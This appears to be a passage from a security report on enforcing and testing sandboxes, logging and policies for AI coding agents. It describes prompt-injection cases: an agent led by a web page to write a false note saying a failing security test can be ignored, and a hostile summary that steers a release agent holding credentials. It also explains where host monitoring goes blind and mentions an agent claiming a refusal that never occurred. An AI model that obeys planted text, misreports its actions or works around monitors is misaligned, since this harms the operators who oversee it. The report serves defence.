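GitHub released a validator for Copilot's managed settings on September 25, 2026, according to *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an article by the consultancy Convective. The validator is meant to reveal badly formed files and unsupported settings, which could prevent a policy from taking effect. It helps with a missing bracket or a misspelt setting, but a well-formed rule can still name the wrong folder.

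Ignoring a broken entry is safe in an allowlist, because the program then permits less than the administrator intended, but unsafe in a list of forbidden destinations, because it permits more. Claude Code has a small instance of the second problem when a forbidden internet address is written ambiguously. It blocks every interpretation it can parse, but if it can parse none, the entry blocks nothing. The command `claude doctor` warns about unreliable entries.

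GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) explains that Copilot's allowlists for tool servers fail closed, meaning Copilot blocks anything it cannot verify. GitHub also warns against relying on a server's name, because users can rename servers. Rules based on the server's start command or web address are harder to evade.

With file-based delivery, even a correct policy places no restrictions on a machine that never receives it, according to GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the file. When GitHub (2026) announced this delivery method, it required the administrator account to own the file and ruled out files that every user can change.

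The harness also has to support the policy. GitHub (2026) describes any client outside a company's policy as a gap. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* gives an example from the editor VS Code, which can run Copilot, Claude and Codex sessions side by side. The Claude and Codex harnesses cannot enforce Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code disables both by default wherever those settings apply. An administrator can allow them again, but their sessions then run without Copilot's managed limits on permissions, sandboxing and tool servers, so the company has to configure each harness separately.

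### Notes that mislead a later session

A sandbox checks whether a process may write to a file, but not whether the text is true. Suppose an agent reads a hostile web page on Monday and adds a line to the project's notes stating that a failing security test is safe to ignore. The notes are inside the project, so the sandbox allows the write. On Tuesday a new session loads the notes as guidance, and nothing marks that line as coming from the web page.

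More and more of what an agent reads comes from earlier sessions. Anthropic lists stored memories, `CLAUDE.md` files, shared work folders and the saved state of scheduled agents as sources. Deleting one copy of a text may not remove it. Li and colleagues found that deleted text returned from a saved transcript.

Making all notes read-only would prevent the problem, but it would also stop the agent from recording anything useful. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing the agent's settings and its skills, which are stored instructions for particular tasks. Anthropic's list of protected files does not include the project's `CLAUDE.md`, which developers may want the agent to update.

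Anthropic expects classifiers will increasingly need to check this material when a session starts. Classifiers miss some attacks, so for code projects it is better to keep the notes under version control and have a person read the changes before the next session uses them. OpenAI already recommends reviewing Codex's changes like any other proposed code change. Such a review does not cover memories and transcripts stored elsewhere. Starting each session in a fresh environment, as claude.ai's code execution does, removes those too but leaves the user without a lasting workspace. Labels that stay with files, like those in FLOWSH, could let a later session treat Monday's line as untrusted without discarding it.

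### Work handed to an agent with wider rights

A child process inherits its parent's limits, so an agent cannot escape them by starting a helper in the same sandbox. Claude Code's subagents, which take on parts of a task, run in the main agent's process and use its sandbox settings. A background session runs in its own process, and its own settings determine whether its commands are sandboxed.

An agent that is already running does not inherit the limits of another agent that sends it a request. Suppose an agent that repairs tests has no network access but writes a summary for a release agent that holds the company's deployment credentials. If a hostile file has influenced the summary, the summary can affect how the release agent uses those credentials, even though neither agent exceeds its own limits. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide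 rights uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them.

Anthropic describes a similar risk with subagents. A subagent can protect the main agent by reading an untrusted page and returning only a few structured facts. But if the main agent trusts that answer more than it would trust the page, a hostile instruction passed along in the answer gains authority. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped such attacks in their tests by passing untrusted data separately from instructions.

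Text can also reach other agents without anyone handing over a task. After Anthropic's internal exercise with the credential-stealing prompt, the researchers posted the prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Somebody then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the team added a unique string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the text.

The best available response is to attach rights to the task as well as to the agent. The release agent would receive a temporary credential that permits only what the original requester may do, and a person would have to approve anything more. The kernel cannot enforce this by itself because it has no record of whose request led to a message, so the service that passes work between agents has to record the original requester and send that information with the task.

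### Isolation and the loss of monitoring

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the processes, files and connections on each computer for signs of an attack. Claude Code's sandboxed commands are ordinary processes on the host, so this software can observe them. Claude Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, which appears to the software as a single opaque process. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why their tools could not see inside, and the answer was that the isolation that confines the agent also blocks monitoring from the host.

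Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs later, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. The logs can help a company reconstruct an incident, but not stop it. They may not even reveal it, because if an agent follows a hostile instruction to send data through a permitted service, the log shows a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks.

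Installing monitoring software inside the virtual machine restores a live view, but hostile code that takes over the guest's kernel can switch the software off or falsify its reports. Monitoring at the boundary, for example in the network proxy, survives this but covers only what enters or leaves the virtual machine. Companies that need full visibility on every computer may reasonably prefer a sandbox in the host's operating system, even though a kernel flaw is then more dangerous.

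Codex exports no logs by default. When a company turns them on, they record whether each tool call was approved or refused, and whether a setting or the user made that decision. They leave out the text of users' prompts unless the company chooses to include it. Tool results can still contain source code or personal data, so OpenAI recommends sending the logs only to systems the company controls.

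### Checking that a limit is active

A settings page is weak evidence that a limit works. The Copilot app shows a summary of its configured policy, but GitHub warns that this does not confirm the sandbox is running. For the command-line version, GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* lists two commands that are more useful than the summary: `/sandbox status` shows whether the current session uses the sandbox, and `/sandbox policy` shows the limits in effect for the current folder.

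The best evidence comes from attempting something harmless that the policy forbids. Microsoft recommends checking what actually happened and not only the agent's reply, which is sensible because a model may decline to try the operation or describe a refusal that never occurred. A test of the file rules could go like this:

1. The operator creates an empty file in the home folder from an ordinary terminal and deletes it. This confirms that nothing else prevents the operation.
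2. The operator asks the agent to create the same file with a shell command. In Claude Code the request has to go through the agent, because commands that users type themselves usually run outside the sandbox.
3. If the agent offers to retry outside the sandbox, the operator declines.
4. The operator looks for the file on the disk.
5. The operator asks for a permitted write inside the project, to make sure that the sandbox has not simply broken everything.

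The operator can repeat the same test through a script, the built-in file tool and each local tool server to see which of them the rule covers. Network rules can be tested with a harmless website that is not on the allowlist, and credential rules with a dummy password file. Microsoft says administrators need to repeat such checks on remote machines and in containers. A passed test applies only to the operation and route the operator tried. It cannot reveal an unpatched kernel flaw or the harm an agent could do through a permitted website.

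Convective recommends keeping the tests in a script and running them after every change, because a tool update can stop a rule from applying without warning. For example, before version 2.1.260, Claude Code's strict mode sandboxed in every session the commands that users typed, but it now does so only in some sessions. Such a change may be reasonable, but a company that relied on the old behaviour would need to know about it.

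When an agent runs unattended, the program that launches it can first attempt the forbidden operations inside the new sandbox and start the agent only if every attempt fails. This also catches problems that `failIfUnavailable` misses, such as a sandbox that starts normally but has the wrong folder in its rules.

Operators also need a record of refusals while the agent works. On macOS, the `codex sandbox` command can log operations the system denies, and a network proxy can log connections it refuses. The logs should be kept where the agent cannot change them. A burst of refusals may mean that an agent is following a hostile instruction, or only that a new library needs access to another folder.

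An empty log may mean that the agent attempted nothing forbidden or that the limit is off. A scheduled test that attempts a harmless but forbidden operation every morning removes much of this doubt. If the refusal does not appear in the log, the test, the limit or the logging has failed, and the operator can pause the agent until someone finds out which.
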